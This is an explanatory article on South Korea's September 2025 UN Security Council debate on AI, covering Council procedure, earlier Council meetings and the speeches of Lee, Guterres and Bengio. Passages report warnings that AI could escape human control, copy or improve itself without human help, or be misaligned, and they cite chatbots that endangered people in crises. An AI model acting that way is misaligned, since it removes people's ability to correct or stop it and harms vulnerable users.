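# South Korea's September 2025 UN Security Council Debate on Artificial Intelligence

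## The debate and the Security Council that held it

On 24 September 2025 the Security Council, the United Nations body with primary responsibility for international peace and security, held an open debate on artificial intelligence (AI), chaired by President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea. The theme was "Artificial intelligence and international peace and security: addressing the complexities ...". Three people briefed the Council before the states spoke: António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General; Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, who joined by video; and Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University. So many states asked to speak that the meeting was resumed twice after the main sitting, and the recordings last about seven hours in total. Lee's main request was that states unite behind the responsible use of AI and that the Council "seek new collective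 responses" to a changing security landscape, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the main sitting.

*High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preview by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, counts the debate as the Council's third formal meeting on AI, after those under the British presidency in July 2023 and the American presidency in December 2024. It was the first open debate on the subject, so countries outside the Council could take part. According to TRT World's *South Korea calls on UNSC, global community to unite* (2025), Lee was also the first South Korean president to lead such a meeting.

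South Korea seems to have settled on the open format fairly late. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) still described the planned meeting as a "high-level briefing", a narrower kind of meeting. South Korea's ambassador to the UN, Jihoon Cha (2025), then announced an open debate in his *Letter dated 19 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative* and told every UN member how to sign up for it.

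### Fifteen members, nine votes, five vetoes

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten to two-year terms. In September 2025 those ten were Algeria, Denmark, Greece, Guyana, Pakistan, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia and South Korea. South Korea's term ended at the end of that year, and under Article 23 of the United Nations Charter a retiring member cannot be re-elected immediately, so other members would have to continue whatever Lee started.

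The Council matters more than other UN bodies because all UN members agree, under Article 25 of the Charter, to carry out its decisions. The General Assembly can mostly only make recommendations. Article 26 also makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments, so weapons that use AI fall fairly clearly within its remit. Chatbots and laboratory software are less clearly covered, and a state that wants the Council to act on them has to argue that they affect international peace.

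A Security Council resolution needs at least nine votes in favour and no veto, which is a vote against by a permanent member. The United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 2025* (2025) lists drafts that failed each condition in the days around the AI debate. On 18 September, South Korea presided over the Council's 10,000th meeting, where the United States vetoed a draft on the Middle East that the other fourteen members supported. On 26 September, the day the AI debate ended, a draft on non-proliferation failed with only four votes in favour.

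A permanent member that dislikes a draft resolution can abstain instead of vetoing it, as the United Nations' *Voting system* page explains, and the draft can still pass if nine other members vote for it. In May 2025 a resolution on South Sudan passed with exactly nine votes in favour and six abstentions.

Procedural questions, including whether to put a subject on the agenda, also take nine votes, but the veto does not apply to them. A permanent member can therefore block a substantive decision about AI, but not a discussion of it that nine members want. This partly explains why the Council meets on contentious new subjects more easily than it agrees on texts about them. Nobody forced a vote on the agenda for this debate.

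The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its members in English alphabetical order, so Russia followed the Republic of Korea (South Korea's official name) in October. The presiding state has no extra vote, but it plans the month's calendar with the other members. By custom, it also holds one meeting on a subject it chooses, called its "signature event". The AI debate was South Korea's signature event. Before such a meeting, the presiding state circulates a concept note that explains the meeting's purpose and suggests questions for speakers. Cha attached one to the letter of 19 September.

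An ambassador normally presides over the Council, but a minister or head of state can do so for the occasion. Lee, who presided that afternoon, announced that he would speak for his own country, gave his statement, and then went back to running the meeting. Under the working methods in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), the president generally speaks last of the fifteen members, but Lee spoke first, straight after the three briefers.

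### Who may speak at which meeting

Under the same working methods, the formats differ in who may speak. In a briefing, invited people report to the Council, and its members may make statements afterwards. In an open debate, countries outside the Council may join the discussion if they ask to. Only Council members can vote. The Council's two earlier formal meetings on AI were "open briefings" in the wording of Cha's concept note, meaning that the public could watch but there was no general invitation to speak.

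An Arria-formula meeting is an informal gathering to which one or more Council members invite their colleagues and often outside experts. It is not legally a meeting of the Council, so it cannot produce a Council decision. Members mostly use it to draw attention to a subject. Greece, France and South Korea held one on AI in April 2025.

The open format greatly increased the number of speakers. The United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) lists 39 UN members from outside the Council as speakers at the first resumed sitting, on 25 September, along with the Holy See, the President of the European Council and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Ten more outside states and Interpol spoke at the final sitting, according to the United Nations list for that day. That makes 49 states without a Council seat in the resumed sittings alone, and others,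 including Poland and the Netherlands, had spoken on the first afternoon.

With that many speakers there was little room for discussion. Cha had asked for statements of no more than three minutes and encouraged countries to speak in groups. Iceland spoke for the five Nordic countries, but few others on the list spoke for a group. On 25 September, 42 speakers delivered statements in turn over three hours and seven minutes, or about four and a half minutes each. The United Nations' *(Resumption 2) Open debate of the Security Council*, which covers the final sitting to its end, records only one formal reply. Pakistan was responding to a delegation it accused of "unfounded accusations", and its reply was more about a dispute between neighbours than about AI.

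(UN sources differ on the date of that last sitting. The title of the recording has 25 September and the table of meetings has 26 September. Türkiye's deputy foreign minister, who opened it, remarked that the debate was "on its third day", which supports the later date.)

### What came out of it

The strongest outcome of a Council meeting is a resolution with binding decisions, such as sanctions or a requirement that every state change its laws, but many resolutions only urge or recommend. A presidential statement ranks below a resolution. The president issues it in the Council's name, without a vote, once all fifteen members have agreed to the wording. It is not always easier to get than a resolution, because a single elected member can hold it up, while a resolution can pass despite abstentions and objections from some elected members. A meeting can also end without any decision or statement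 in the Council's name.

The AI debate ended without a recorded outcome. The outcome column in the table of meetings is blank for all three sittings. Cha's letter offered member states "a platform" to exchange views and contained no plan for a text. *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, the UN's press summary of the first afternoon, mentions no adoption. On the last day, the chair noted that no speakers remained on the list and adjourned the meeting.

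The lack of an outcome text is not strong evidence that the debate failed. Between February and mid-November 2025 the Council held nine meetings that, like this one, came under the broad agenda item "Maintenance of international peace and security" and ran over into resumed sittings. Seven of the nine ended without a text. The exceptions were a meeting in July, at which the Council unanimously adopted a resolution, and the UN Security Council's *10024th meeting* (2025), held on 24 October under Russia's presidency, which produced only the seventh presidential statement of the year. The Council adopted fewer resolutions and presidential statements in 2025 than in 2024, according to the United Nations' annual review of Council practice.

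The Council could have adopted a text, but that would have been unusual, and agreeing on one about AI would have been hard. Any presidential statement needed the agreement of the United States, whose representative told the meeting that his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over the governance of AI. A cautious text might have avoided that objection. Nothing in Cha's letter suggests that South Korea sought one, and the absence of a text points more to modest aims than to a failed negotiation.

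### Three kinds of risk

Speakers used the term "AI" for very different things, and the dangers they described have different causes. It helps to separate military AI, the misuse of civilian AI, and loss of control.

Military AI is AI that armed forces use, for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to choosing targets. States have argued longest about one kind, lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without further human action, and they still have not agreed on how to define them. Some speakers described such weapons as already in use. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, said that autonomous munitions had played a part in the recent fighting between India and Pakistan, and that AI reduces the time left for diplomacy. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said in the United Nations' *(resumed) Open debate of the Security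 Council* that in the wars now under way "human fingers even today are often not on the triggers". Brazil's representative raised a different military use, citing reports that AI had helped to compile lists of targets in Gaza. Such software can influence an attack even when a person gives the final order.

Misuse of civilian AI means that someone uses an ordinary system to do harm, and the system does what that person wants. Bengio warned that AI lowers the barriers to developing chemical and biological weapons and already makes cyberattacks easier. Guyana's foreign minister said that parties to conflicts were using AI to evade the Council's sanctions. Interpol's representative talked about impersonation scams and sexual blackmail. Not all of this is obviously the Council's business. A scam with a cloned voice, for example, is ordinarily a matter for the police. Biological weapons are the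 Council's business, and since 2004 its resolution 1540 has obliged every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can happen without anyone intending harm. Bengio told the Council that scientists do not yet know how to design AI that will always follow instructions, and that people might irreversibly lose control of such systems if they surpassed human abilities. He asked governments to plan for this even if the probability is small. Guatemala's foreign minister was unusually specific and suggested that the Council consider setting red lines for AI development. His examples were AI that repeatedly improves itself, AI that copies itself without human help, and AI that helps make weapons of mass destruction, though the last is a form of misuse. The American representative dismissed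 these concerns, listing "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that endanger progress.

Much of the confusion in the debate came from two meanings of the word "control". Guterres demanded human control over the use of force, a rule for armies that would require a person to make the decision to kill. Bengio spoke of humans losing control of the AI system itself. An autonomous weapon that works as designed breaks Guterres's rule without any loss of control in Bengio's sense, and humans could lose control of a system in a company's data centre that has no connection to any weapon.

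Several speakers conflated the harm people do with AI with the danger of AI escaping human control. The foreign minister of Belarus moved within a few sentences from drones to a warning that self-teaching AI could "doom humankind", and concluded that AI must stay under human control. Lee said that if AI escaped human control, the result would be rampant disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks, although these are mostly things people do with AI that is under their control.

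The distinction matters in practice because a measure against one of these dangers may do nothing about another. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not hinder a group using a commercial chatbot to help make a pathogen. Neither that treaty nor better policing would require a company to show that it can still stop its own most capable system.

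## 2023 to September 2025: earlier Council meetings and South Korea's preparation

Speakers had raised all three dangers in the Council before Lee's debate. They had also argued for more than two years, without settling the question, about whether the Council was the right place to discuss AI. South Korea joined this argument when it took its seat in January 2024, but did most of its work on AI outside the Council.

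### July 2023: the British meeting

In 2021, while China held the Council presidency, it hosted an Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies. Its ambassador, Zhang Jun, later said that this meeting had brought AI to the Council's attention for the first time. The British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the Council's first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, less than eight months after the release of ChatGPT.

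Britain's ambassador, Barbara Woodward, set out the briefing's purpose in the UN Security Council's *Concept note for the Security Council briefing* (2023). She listed uses of AI such as monitoring ceasefires and clearing mines, and risks ranging from deepfakes and cyberattacks to more general AI, "as yet undeveloped", that might endanger humanity. She asked how Council members could promote the safe development of AI, how the UN could use it in its own peace work and with what precautions, and how the Council could better monitor and prevent the risk of AI making conflicts worse. She made modest suggestions for the Council itself. It could give experts a platform, speak up for international cooperation, and take account of AI in the mandates and resolutions it would adopt anyway. Cleverly also promoted a British summit, telling the Council that world leaders would meet in Britain that autumn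 to discuss AI safety.

According to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the expected briefers two weeks before the meeting were Guterres, the technology investor Kai-Fu Lee, and Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind. Guterres instead spoke alongside Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

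Clark mainly argued that governments could not leave AI to companies (UN Security Council, official record of the *9381st meeting*, 2023). Companies had the computers, data and money, he said, so they would keep deciding how the technology developed unless states built up their own expertise. He also warned that people could misuse capable systems, since one that helps with biology may also help make biological weapons, and that nobody properly understood how the systems worked. He compared this to building engines without the science of combustion.

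Clark proposed testing as the remedy. No agreed standards existed for checking the most advanced systems for dangerous abilities or safety flaws, so governments had to deal with companies that knew far more than they did. He thought any regulation that began with grand ideas and no means of measurement would fail. Clark had a commercial interest in how governments regulated AI, but he was asking for more scrutiny of companies like his own.

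Zeng said that existing AI only processed information and understood nothing, so people should never let it make life-and-death decisions. He also wanted humans to have real control of weapons, which meant, among other things, not overloading operators with information. Yet he believed that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term. He suggested that the Council set up a working group on AI, because experts could agree more easily than diplomats and then advise the members. This was the most specific proposal for the Council that day, but no member took it up.

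Guterres focused mostly on bodies other than the Council. He welcomed calls for a new UN agency for AI, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and he wanted states to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. He admitted that AI would be harder to govern than nuclear material because powerful models were already available to the public, software could cross borders almost without trace, and private companies led the field.

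The US representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, welcomed further discussion of "when and how to take action" against governments or armed groups that misused AI, but he proposed no specific task for the Council. He asked states to endorse a US political declaration that set out voluntary principles for the military use of AI.

Zhang asked for more safeguards than DeLaurentis did. He said that humans had to keep the ability to "press the pause button at critical moments" and that countries had to prevent machines from killing autonomously. He wanted the UN to coordinate the work, and he thought the Council could study how AI was affecting conflicts. He also complained that "certain developed countries" obstructed the technological progress of others, which Chinese diplomats repeated at the later meetings.

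Russia objected to the meeting itself. Its representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said that the British concept note contained no concrete argument linking AI to international peace. He said he had put the question to an AI system, and he read out its reply, which named cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and disinformation as threats. Although this reply supported the British case better than his own, Polyanskiy concluded that the link was "somewhat artificial" and that the AI agreed with him.

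His more serious argument was that the Council would be duplicating other work. He said that specialised groups were already discussing autonomous weapons and the security of computer networks, that the scientific groundwork would take years, and that a parallel discussion in the Council would only hinder these efforts. Russia also opposed any supranational body to oversee AI, which put it at odds with Guterres.

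Brazil and Ghana also doubted that the Council was the right venue. Brazil's ambassador said that AI was mainly a civilian technology, that it was premature to treat it chiefly as a security problem, and that the General Assembly was better suited to a long discussion. Ghana's representative said that writing the rules should not be "the preserve of the Security Council". They worried that fifteen states would decide something that affected everyone. An open debate partly addresses that worry but not Russia's objection. Switzerland and Malta, by contrast, wanted the Council to follow AI actively and respond early to threats.

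### October 2024: a presidential statement on science

Council members met informally in December 2023 to discuss AI and disinformation, and in May 2024 to discuss how AI might help peace operations. They came closest to an agreed text with a presidential statement of 21 October 2024, which Switzerland proposed while it held the presidency.

Four experts briefed the Council that morning on how scientific advances might affect peace. One of them, Robin Geiss, director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), spoke about quantum computing and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work (UNIDIR, 2024). Switzerland had put its draft statement under a "silence procedure" until that morning (Security Council Report, 2024). Under that procedure, a text counts as agreed unless a member objects before the deadline. The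 Council adopted the statement unanimously.

In the UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2024), the members recognised that several fields of science were converging and might bring an "unprecedented acceleration in capabilities", with good or bad effects on peace. The statement does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". The members expressed a "continued commitment" to take scientific advances into account more systematically, "where appropriate, and in line with its mandate", but they did not create a working group, set dates or request a report.

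A government that thinks AI lies outside the Council's mandate could accept all of this without giving anything up. The negotiations were private, but that is probably why all fifteen members, including Russia, could agree. The statement was still of some use later. When the Council next discussed AI, Switzerland and Japan both cited that October meeting to argue that the Council should keep discussing it.

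### December 2024: the American meeting

The second formal meeting on AI took place on 19 December 2024, with US Secretary of State Antony Blinken presiding a month before he left office. Much of his speech described what his government had already done (UN Security Council, *9821st meeting*, 2024). American companies had made voluntary safety commitments, the General Assembly had adopted a US resolution on AI by consensus, and nearly 60 governments had accepted US guidelines on the military use of AI. He asked the Council's members to condemn malicious uses of AI.

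Blinken then went much further than DeLaurentis had in 2023. He said the Council had adapted to terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons, and now had to "help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". The mention of enforcement was significant because the Council can impose sanctions. But Blinken proposed no text, and the next administration did not share his view.

The two outside briefers were less worried than Clark and Zeng had been. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Council there was no evidence that existing AI posed an existential risk, or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He thought these systems could not really reason or plan. He expected machines to surpass human intellect, probably within a decade or two, but believed built-in guardrails would keep them obedient. He asked governments to remove obstacles to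 open-source foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems that anyone may download and adapt. He cited the 650 million downloads of Llama, Meta's own family of such models.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, was concerned that a few companies and countries held most of the computing power. She asked for public investment and an international research institute with hubs in many countries. South Korea later chose different briefers, Choi and Bengio. Choi came from Li's institute at Stanford, but Bengio's views on losing control of AI are close to the opposite of LeCun's.

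China's ambassador, Fu Cong, pointed to a recent meeting in Lima at which Xi Jinping and Joe Biden had affirmed that humans must control nuclear weapons. He again attacked "small cliques" and barriers to technology, and called for risk assessment, testing and clear guidelines. He addressed these proposals to the international community and wanted the UN to be the main channel for them. Unlike Zhang, who had suggested that the Council study AI in conflicts, Fu proposed no task for the Council.

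Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, made a new argument for keeping AI out of the Council. In September 2024 the UN's members had adopted the Global Digital Compact, agreeing to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. He said the Council had no place in that structure and should leave the subject alone. He also accused the United States of writing rules for others and exempting itself. As an example, he said that eight days earlier Washington had blacklisted four Russian technology companies, one of which had beaten a Google team in a facial-recognition contest.

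Most of the other members wanted the Council to continue. Slovenia's representative said the risks were already real, citing reports that AI had helped to identify targets in Gaza. France suggested using AI to monitor whether states were complying with sanctions. These suggestions fitted into the Council's existing work and did not require it to regulate the technology.

### South Korea's work outside the Council

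South Korea's ambassador, Joonkook Hwang, told the same meeting that AI could threaten peace both because people abused it and because it might escape human control. As an example of abuse, he cited North Korea, which steals cryptocurrency to pay for its weapons programmes. He then described what South Korea had done about AI, nearly all of it outside the Council.

On the military side, this meant the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). South Korea and the Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in 2023, where participants endorsed a "Call to Action". Kenya, Singapore and the United Kingdom joined them as hosts of the second, held in Seoul in September 2024, which ended with a "Blueprint for Action". Hwang said the Blueprint deals with the effects of AI on international peace and with principles for its responsible use by armed forces, and he called it a stepping stone.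 Neither document is a treaty, and Russia, which has attacked the summits as a Western format, does not accept them as a basis for further work.

The word "responsible" reflects South Korea's approach, which assumes that armies will use AI and tries to influence how they do so. Its deputy ambassador said in April 2025 that AI is an enabling technology with risks and benefits, and that it needs different treatment from traditional arms control, which relies on prohibition. Governments that want to ban some autonomous weapons may still find the summits useful, but the summits were not a campaign for a ban.

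The AI Seoul Summit, a civilian meeting, took place in May 2024, four months before REAIM met in the same city. It was the second in the series that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its main outcome was the Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI, with an annex on international cooperation in the science of AI safety. The Seoul summit added innovation and inclusion to Bletchley's official subject of safety, and Hwang gave all three equal weight when he described the declaration to the Council.

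South Korea's most lasting contribution before the debate was probably a General Assembly resolution on military AI. In October 2024, it and the Netherlands introduced a draft in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. According to the United Nations press summary, 165 states voted for it, and North Korea and Russia voted against. Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained. The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/239 on 24 December, five days after Blinken's meeting. That vote was 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly library's record. The lower total in favour does not necessarily mean that any state changed its position, because seven fewer states voted than in the committee.

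It was the Assembly's first resolution on military AI, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). States had previously discussed the subject in smaller groups outside the UN, so the resolution took South Korea's project from an invitation-only summit to the whole UN membership. It also broadened the UN's discussion of military AI, which had mostly been about autonomous weapons.

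The central sentence of the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024) affirms that international law "applies to matters governed by it" throughout the life cycle of military AI. The resolution names the UN Charter, human rights law and international humanitarian law, which is the law of war. The life cycle runs from a system's design to its retirement, so a government cannot easily claim that legal questions begin only when a soldier switches the system on. The phrase "matters governed by it" weakens the commitment somewhat, because states can agree that the law applies to whatever it governs and still disagree about what it requires of, say, the engineers who train a targeting system.

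The Assembly also encouraged states to address risks including arms races, miscalculation, a lower threshold for starting a war, and the spread of military AI to armed groups. It also called on states to narrow the gap between richer and poorer countries in responsible military AI. The resolution is not binding, but its large majority is evidence of what governments would accept. Of the Council's five permanent members, only Russia opposed it and none abstained.

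The resolution led to a report by Guterres, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (UN document A/80/78), dated 5 June 2025. It summarizes what governments wrote to him about the opportunities and challenges of military AI, "without prejudice to their individual positions", and nobody had to agree to its contents. As a result, many governments had to work out a position on the subject and put it in writing before the September debate.

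### April 2025: an informal meeting with Greece and France

On 4 April 2025, South Korea organised an Arria-formula meeting on AI with Greece and France, co-sponsored by Armenia, Italy and the Netherlands. All UN members and accredited non-governmental organisations could attend, so the three organisers had in effect tried out the subject on a wider audience five months before the open debate.

The organisers, Greece, France and the Republic of Korea, asked in their concept note, *Harnessing safe, inclusive, trustworthy AI for the maintenance of international peace* (2025), what practical responses the UN could offer to the many existing AI initiatives. They also asked how these initiatives helped to keep the peace, and how the UN, including the Council, could use responsible AI. Their last question was about defending peace operations against cyberattacks, hate speech and disinformation.

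Charlotte Scaddan, an adviser in the UN's communications department, told the meeting that false stories about UN missions were already endangering the missions' staff, and that AI had made such stories almost free to produce. Deepfakes had circulated during the conflicts in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan.

The Council could adopt some of the suggestions by its own decision. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at UNIDIR, proposed that it hold a yearly session to assess the state of AI and its implications for peace, according to the United Nations' *Arria formula meeting organized by Greece, France and the Republic of Korea*, an automatic transcript. The Greek ambassador, who chaired, wanted the mandates of all peace operations to include a provision on the responsible use of AI. Slovenia's deputy ambassador pointed out that some of the Council's committees already reviewed certain technological threats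 periodically, and thought the full Council could do the same.

The American position had changed after Donald Trump became president in January. The American chargé d'affaires said that restricting AI development would "paralyze one of the most promising technologies seen in generations" and hand the initiative to hostile actors. She was enthusiastic about AI as a tool for peacekeepers and armed forces, but did not mention international norms, which Blinken had, less than four months earlier, wanted the Council to enforce. A strong Council role had thus lost its most powerful supporter well before South Korea chose AI as the subject of its signature event.

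Russia's position had hardly changed. Its representative said that AI was not directly related to international peace and that the Council lacked the expertise to discuss it. She asked who would decide which uses of AI were responsible, and suspected it would be a small group of countries. China's representative thought the Council and UN missions could use AI themselves, gradually and within their mandates.

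South Korea's deputy ambassador sounded more relaxed than Hwang had in December. He said that earlier discussions had suffered from fears of an "AI apocalypse", and that continued dialogue had produced a more balanced view. He described a "smart camp" project in which South Korean peacekeepers in South Sudan were testing AI and other technology to manage their base and watch their surroundings. The change of tone may have reflected the occasion more than policy, since in September Lee himself returned to the danger of losing control.

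### The concept note for the September debate

The *Concept note for the Security Council high-level open debate* (UN Security Council, 2025, S/2025/593) sets out South Korea's case for the open debate. The UN issued it on 22 September, two days before the meeting, which left governments little time to base their speeches on it.

In the note, South Korea called AI "the ultimate dual-use technology", meaning that the same systems serve civilian and military purposes. AI could help peacekeepers and warn of crises, and it could also help someone design new weapons of mass destruction. South Korea claimed a role for the Council only where the use or misuse of AI touched the Council's existing responsibilities, such as peace operations, conflict prevention and checks on the spread of weapons.

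South Korea also answered the complaint about duplication. It wrote that some risks cut across several fields and might fall outside the remit of every other UN process, so the Council could at least draw attention to them. This is a reasonable reply to Russia, because a group that deals only with autonomous weapons will not discuss AI-assisted pathogens. But it is a limited reply, because drawing attention to a risk is much less than acting on it. The day before the debate, Security Council Report still found members divided over the Council's role, though most agreed on AI's dangers and benefits.

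South Korea asked the speakers four questions. The first was how states could use AI to advance peace and security, and how they should guide its development and use towards that end. This question concerned governments' own conduct, so a country could answer it without mentioning the Council.

The second was how the Council could help ensure that people apply AI responsibly and in line with international law. South Korea also wanted to hear how AI could support the Council's ordinary work, from early warning and peace talks to recovery after war, especially in fragile regions. A speaker who disliked regulation could talk about better peacekeeping, as the American chargé had done in April.

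South Korea's third and most direct question was which risks from the misuse of AI were most urgent, and what the Council could do about them with its existing tools and mandates. Britain had asked a similar question in 2023, about how the Council could monitor and prevent the risk of AI aggravating conflicts. South Korea's wording was narrower in one respect, because "misuse" does not cover loss of control, the danger that Bengio was coming to describe. The note mentions "unintended consequences" elsewhere, but South Korea did not invite states to discuss that danger in any of its questions.

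Finally, South Korea asked how the Council could reinforce the work on responsible AI already under way in the UN and elsewhere, including South Korea's own summits and resolution. Because the question was about how the Council could support other bodies, a government could answer it helpfully and still believe that the General Assembly should make the rules.

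## 24 September 2025: what Lee and the three briefers said

In a short statement before the meeting, Lee gave a grander reason for holding it than the concept note had. He said that when the UN was founded eighty years earlier, its main concern was how to manage the new threat of nuclear weapons, and that AI now needed "new governance" too, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Presides Over Security Council Open Debate*. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created a commission on atomic energy, but Lee's speech at the meeting that afternoon made no comparable proposal for AI.

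### Lee's tiger cub and his knife

Lee began by comparing today's AI to a very cute tiger cub, an image he took from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks. The cub, he said, may grow into a predator that devours us or into a beloved companion like Derpy, the tiger in the animated film *KPop Demon Hunters*.

In CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, Hinton says the owner of such a cub should worry "unless you can be very sure" that it will not want to kill them once it has grown up. He put the risk of AI eventually taking control from humans at 10 to 20 percent. Lee kept the cub but left out the need to be very sure it was safe. He also added a good outcome, and did not indicate how likely either future was.

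He then compared AI to a knife, which brings joy in the hands of a chef and does harm in the hands of a robber. Lee's main recommendation, the responsible use of AI, addresses the kind of misuse the knife illustrates. It is less helpful against the loss of control illustrated by the tiger, because nobody is using an AI that has escaped control. Lee did say that AI might soon judge and decide for itself like a human being, but he concluded from this, too, that the future depends on how wisely people use the tool.

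Lee next warned that if countries let change drag them along unprepared, the technological divide could become a "silicon curtain" worse than the iron curtain that split Europe in the Cold War. He also said that if AI did lead to humanity's downfall, it would probably be because states had failed to agree on common norms. ("Downfall" is the word in the United Nations transcript. The translation in Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Jaemyung's Opening Remarks at the UN Security Council Open Debate* has "extinction", which is closer to what Hinton and Bengio warn about.) Norms alone might not be enough, though. Bengio had just told the Council that scientists do not know how to build AI that reliably follows instructions, so a government could not comply with a rule that required it.

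Lee insisted that technical progress cannot be reversed. AI is becoming a key factor in national power, he argued, so trying to turn it back like the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, is neither possible nor realistic. This is convincing insofar as it is hard to imagine a major power giving up AI altogether, but none of the three briefers had asked for that. Lee's argument leaves open how fast AI should develop and under what conditions. States could still require tests before a company releases a system, or limit how large a system anyone may train.

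Lee proposed, instead of reversal, that states compete for their national interest while cooperating for the benefit of humankind. The United States and the Soviet Union did something like this when they limited some of their missiles and went on competing over nearly everything else. Being able to count each other's launchers from space helped them. With AI, the systems that give a country an advantage may be the same ones that frighten its rivals, so Lee's approach needs some way for competitors to check on each other. He did not suggest one, although Bengio had spoken about this problem shortly before.

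Lee asked the Council to "once again assess the changing security landscape" and look for collective responses, as it had with terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council took concrete action by ordering all states to stop the financing of terrorism and creating a committee to monitor what they did. Lee proposed no resolution or presidential statement on AI, no new body, and no date for the Council to return to the subject. South Korea had three months left in its term, and requesting a report due in 2026 would have been an easy way to keep the subject before the Council after South Korea left.

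South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Republic of Korea Demonstrates Leadership in International Peace and Security* (2025), credits the country with leading the adoption of three Council resolutions on other subjects that month. They covered sanctions over Sudan, missing persons in Iraq and Kuwait, and a force to suppress gangs in Haiti. Each extended or replaced something the Council already had in place, but it had nothing on AI to extend. The ministry measured the success of the AI debate by Lee's message and by the 83 speakers who took part over the three days.

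Lee was more specific about work in other forums. South Korea was chairing Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, and he promised to promote an "APEC AI Initiative". He said it was meant to make AI innovation contribute to prosperity, and APEC's leaders adopted it that autumn. It was the only new international text he mentioned, and APEC has no responsibility for weapons or war. He also listed what South Korea had already done, including its military AI resolution and a resolution on emerging technologies in the Human Rights Council.

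### Guterres's four priorities

Guterres had opened the meeting with more definite requests. The most definite was for a binding treaty by 2026, the same date he had asked for in July 2023, to ban lethal autonomous weapons systems that operate without human control. Which weapons it covered would depend on how much control a human must have. He also said people had to keep control and judgement in "every use of force", which sounds stricter. Until states eliminate nuclear weapons, he added, any decision to use them must rest with humans.

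His second priority was regulation that covers a system from design to decommissioning. For military AI, he called for legal reviews, human accountability and safeguards against misuse, and he said that AI must never make it easier to acquire prohibited weapons. He praised the REAIM summits but also wanted a process with wider membership. He urged states to begin the "dedicated and inclusive process" that he had recommended in his report on military AI that summer. That would be a matter for the General Assembly, to which he had presented the report.

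He also warned that deepfakes aimed at peace talks, elections and humanitarian access could mislead people in conflict zones, and asked governments, platforms, media and civil society to cooperate in detecting them. This cooperation was to include fast, verified attribution, because a forged video of a general ordering an attack can do its damage within hours.

The last of the four was the gap between countries that have AI and countries that do not. Guterres asked for investment in talent, public infrastructure and more diverse data, and for fair access to computing power. He had published a report the month before on voluntary ways to pay for this. Earlier in the speech he had mentioned that large AI models' use of energy and water and the competition for minerals for the hardware also cause tension, which diplomats discuss less often.

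Guterres used part of his briefing to promote the two new bodies the General Assembly had set up in August. According to Security Council Report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was to have 40 members serving three-year terms in their personal capacity. It would present a yearly report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which would alternate between Geneva and New York. Guterres said he would soon invite nominations for the Panel. Bengio, who spoke next that afternoon, later became its co-chair with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, according to a United Nations press conference in mid-2026.

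Guterres's speech gave the Security Council rather little to do, even though he was addressing it. He mentioned the Council once in his priorities, saying that it and member states had to make sure military uses of AI comply with international law.

### Bengio's forecast and his three risks

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence by more than 100 independent experts, with backing from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN. He told the Council that if past trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks "in as little as five years, maybe 10". He said he had no crystal ball, but that progress might speed up because companies were beginning to use AI to do AI research.

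Bengio's case that AI is dangerous depends on both the forecast and his claim that nobody knows how to make such capable machines dependable. The forecast alone is not enough, since a very capable machine that did as people asked might be welcome. He then described three risks.

One was concentration of power. Bengio was concerned that an AI system as capable as a human could help its owner develop other powerful technologies, so a small lead might grow into economic, political or military dominance by a few companies, countries or individuals. Fei-Fei Li had complained to the Council in December 2024 about how few organisations held the computing power, but she was mostly thinking of who gets to do research.

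The other two were malicious use, such as AI that helps someone develop a biological weapon, and misalignment, meaning that a system does not behave as people intend. To show that misalignment is already a problem, Bengio cited recent tragic incidents in which chatbots had contributed to endangering people in mental health crises. Such cases show that companies cannot fully control how their products behave. They are weaker evidence for loss of control, the extreme version of misalignment, because a chatbot that gives terrible advice is not resisting being switched off. For that risk, Bengio relied on extrapolation and the size of the stakes.

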